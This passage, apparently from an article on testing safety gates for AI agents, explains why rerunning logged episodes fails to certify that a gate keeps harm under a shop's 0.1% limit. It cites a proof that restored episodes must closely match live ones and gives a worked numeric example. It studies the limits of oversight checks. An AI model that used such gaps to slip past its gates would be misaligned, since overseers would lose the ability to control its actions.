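Old logs were useless for a change of model because the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes. Every episode would have had to be rerun from the beginning.

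It is also unclear whether partial reruns would work for rare violations. The harm rates in this test were hundreds of times higher than the shop's 0.1% limit, and the reruns underestimated them by up to about a percentage point. Zhao and colleagues prove that if restored episodes differ too much from live ones, no number of reruns can certify a gate. Suppose the shop's new gate blocks a call in 14% of episodes and the other 86% are harmless. To support the 0.1% limit, restoring an episode must change the probability of harm by less than about 0.7 percentage points, even if the true harm rate is zero. The researchers checked only that the restored files matched.
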